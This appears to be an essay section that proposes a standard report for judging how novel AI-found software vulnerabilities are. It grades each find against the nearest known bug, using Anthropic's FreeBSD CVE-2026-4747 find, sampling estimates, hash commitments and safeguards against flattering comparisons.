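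Outsiders can't always run this test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for access to Mythos for cybersecurity work. But Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that the company found with an unreleased research model. Only Anthropic, or an evaluator it gives access to, could run the test on those. If a chain uses more than one bug, each bug also needs its own report, since one step may use a familiar flaw and the next an unusual one.

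### The report for one FreeBSD bug

The published accounts of CVE-2026-4747 are enough to complete about half of the form.

| Item | CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|
| Inputs | FreeBSD's source code, one assigned file per agent, an instruction to find a vulnerability, no internet access. Exact version of the code: unknown |
| Log | Unknown |
| Designated seed | None |
| Nearest known bug | CVE-2007-3999 in MIT Kerberos, the closest found so far in public CVE records. Cut-off: 18 March 2026, the day before the report to FreeBSD |
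| Grades | Location 0, form 0, root cause 0, trigger path 1, ancestry 1, exploitation unknown |
| Judge | No independent judge. The grades are illustrative |
| Runs without the seed | Not applicable. Runs without MIT's code in the source tree: unknown |

The version field in Anthropic's record is empty, which matters because only recent copies of FreeBSD's source include MIT's file.

The cut-off is a substitute for the day the search began, which is also unknown. The record dates the discovery to 20 March, a day after Anthropic sent its report to FreeBSD, so that is evidently when someone logged the find. The choice of date makes no difference here because the Kerberos bug had been public since 2007, but it could change the result for a find whose closest relative had been public for only a few weeks.

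The public evidence in the rows for the designated seed and the grades supports the claim that Claude found an old mistake again, and nobody is known to have pointed it there. Anthropic could probably fill in the version and the log from its own files. Doing the missing runs would take more work but no new method.

### What a total of 100 finds can hide

The next table uses invented numbers. Two teams each announce 100 finds, and one of them announces 300 a year later. Independent judges grade each find's root cause against the nearest known bug, using the same collection of known bugs and the same cut-off date throughout.

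| Root-cause grade | Team A | Team B | Team A, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the same mistake | 80 | 40 | 280 |
| 1, a different operation in the same overlooked situation | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| 2, nothing in common at this level | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The first two totals are equal, but Team B has five times as many discoveries without a close precedent. Team B's results are more relevant to someone worried about mistakes that nobody has thought to look for. A software company that wants to remove every copy of a known mistake might reasonably hire Team A.

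In the second year, near finds alone triple Team A's total. That is real progress in searching, and attackers with the same system would benefit too. But it isn't evidence that the system has become better at recognising unfamiliar mistakes, which a reader might infer from a headline about 300 zero-days.

The 80 near finds could also be worth splitting by whether the system was given an example of the mistake. Suppose they repeat only four old mistakes, 20 times each, and the system had an example in 60 cases. The other 20 finds would then be better evidence of what it can recognise by itself, though memory could still explain them.

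Grading errors matter most for the rarest group. If a judge wrongly graded 5% of Team A's 280 near finds as a 2 (far), that would add 14 false cases to the five real ones, and most finds labelled far would be near. A second judge should therefore check every 2 before a team publishes the total.

Anthropic has published a similar split for its Firefox test, but it separated the bugs by ease instead of distance. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the results, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at least partly in about 84% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview's rate was 85.2%, while Opus 4.6's fell to 7.6%. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in only 4.4% of attempts on the remaining bugs, so most of the 181 working exploits it produced on the full set probably relied on the two easy bugs.

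### Grading thousands of finds

A developer with thousands of finds can't reasonably compare each one with the whole public record. Suppose it takes two hours to look for a find's nearest known bug and 15 minutes to grade the pair. One judge would need about 11,400 hours for all 5,087 of Anthropic's reported finds, but only 450 hours for a random sample of 200.

The sample would be precise enough for most purposes. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n is roughly

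1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 20 of the 200 finds got a 2 for root cause, the estimate would be 10%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points, or roughly 300 to 720 of the 5,087 finds. If none of the 200 got a 2, the true share could be as high as about 1.5%, or 76 finds.

The sample must be random, and someone other than the developer should draw it after removing duplicates. If the developer chose the finds it considered interesting, the sample would tend to overstate the usual distance. The developer should still publish a full report for any bug it features in an announcement, because readers will judge the system by those examples and a random sample will probably miss them.

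The security firms that review Anthropic's finds could do some of this work, since they already have to reproduce and understand each bug. But Anthropic sends most of its reported finds straight to maintainers, so the firms would also need to see a sample of those. They would sometimes discover that there was no real bug to grade.

### Finds that are still secret

If the developer names the seed before a patch exists, attackers can learn what to look for, particularly if the found bug is a close variant. The developer can instead publish only a hash of the report at first. After the patch, it publishes the report, and anyone can hash the text to check that it hasn't changed. Anthropic already does this for the other details of each find, so it would only have to add the new fields.

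The hash should cover the whole record. If a developer hashed "CVE-2007-3999" on its own, anyone could identify it by hashing every CVE identifier until one matched. A full record contains details outsiders can't guess, and a shorter one can include a long random string to prevent guessing.

A commitment also needs a date that outsiders can verify. Anthropic's ledger gives 20 March 2026 as the date committed for CVE-2026-4747, but the sealed record contains a creation time of 14 May. Unless that time is wrong, Anthropic computed the record's hash no earlier than 14 May, when FreeBSD's patch had been public for seven weeks. Anthropic does state that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the hash. Garrity noted on 9 June that the bug was still missing from the ledger.

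That gap hardly matters for proving who found the FreeBSD bug, because FreeBSD credited Carlini and Claude. It would matter for a seed, because there is usually no other public evidence of what a team gave its system. The team should publish a hash of its seed list through an independent timestamping service before the search starts. It can commit to the nearest known bug and the grades later.

The wait for the full report should usually be short. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently sets a limit of 90 days. Starting with reports from January 2027, the default will be 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and 45 days for others. Anthropic also generally plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

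It makes an exception for patterns that affect many projects, where it aims to inform all the maintainers first. Those finds will often be near variants of each other, so some of the clearest examples of small distances may stay secret longest. In the meantime, a developer can publish the overall split by grade, because saying that 80 of 100 finds repeat known mistakes doesn't reveal which ones.

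### Choosing a flattering seed

Requiring teams to compare a find with the nearest known bug removes most of the benefit of choosing an unrelated seed for the comparison. A team could still search a small collection or search without much effort, which is harder to prevent.

A default collection would help, such as public CVE records and the project's own commit history up to the day before the search began. Developers could list any further collections separately. They should also record the search terms and the time spent, so that readers can tell whether "no close match found" followed a ten-minute search or a two-day one.

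Outsiders should be able to submit a closer bug later. Anthropic's ledger already keeps mistaken advisory identifiers visible after a correction, with a line through them. If corrected grades also stayed visible, readers could see how often a developer had overstated its distances. A few embarrassing corrections would probably encourage careful searches more than a longer form would.

A team could still game the report by leaving a useful hint out of its description of the inputs, and nobody outside would know unless an evaluator had access to the complete logs. But the omission would make the report false about a specific item, which is easier to investigate than a general impression of novelty.

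### Does severity matter more?

Severity matters more than distance when deciding what to patch first. A bug that lets strangers take over a server is more urgent than one that only crashes a test program, even if the first is a close copy of a known bug and the second is highly original. Distance grades shouldn't change the patching order, and a maintainer with a long queue shouldn't have to fill in the form.

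But severity doesn't measure how much an AI system worked out for itself, which is usually what people want to know from a claim about its abilities. Severity ratings also depend on who gives them. Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity to 88.0% of 1,868 finds. Cohen's kappa, calculated from Anthropic's table of those ratings, is 0.78, which is fairly high, although it's unclear whether the firms could see Claude's ratings first. Among finds that both Claude and maintainers had rated by Garrity's later count, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply rules specific to their projects.

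Defenders can also use the nearest known bug. A small distance suggests that the same mistake may exist elsewhere, and the older bug's record may describe how people found and fixed it. If the FreeBSD report had named the Kerberos flaw, maintainers of other programs descended from the University of Michigan's code would have had a reason to check their own copies.
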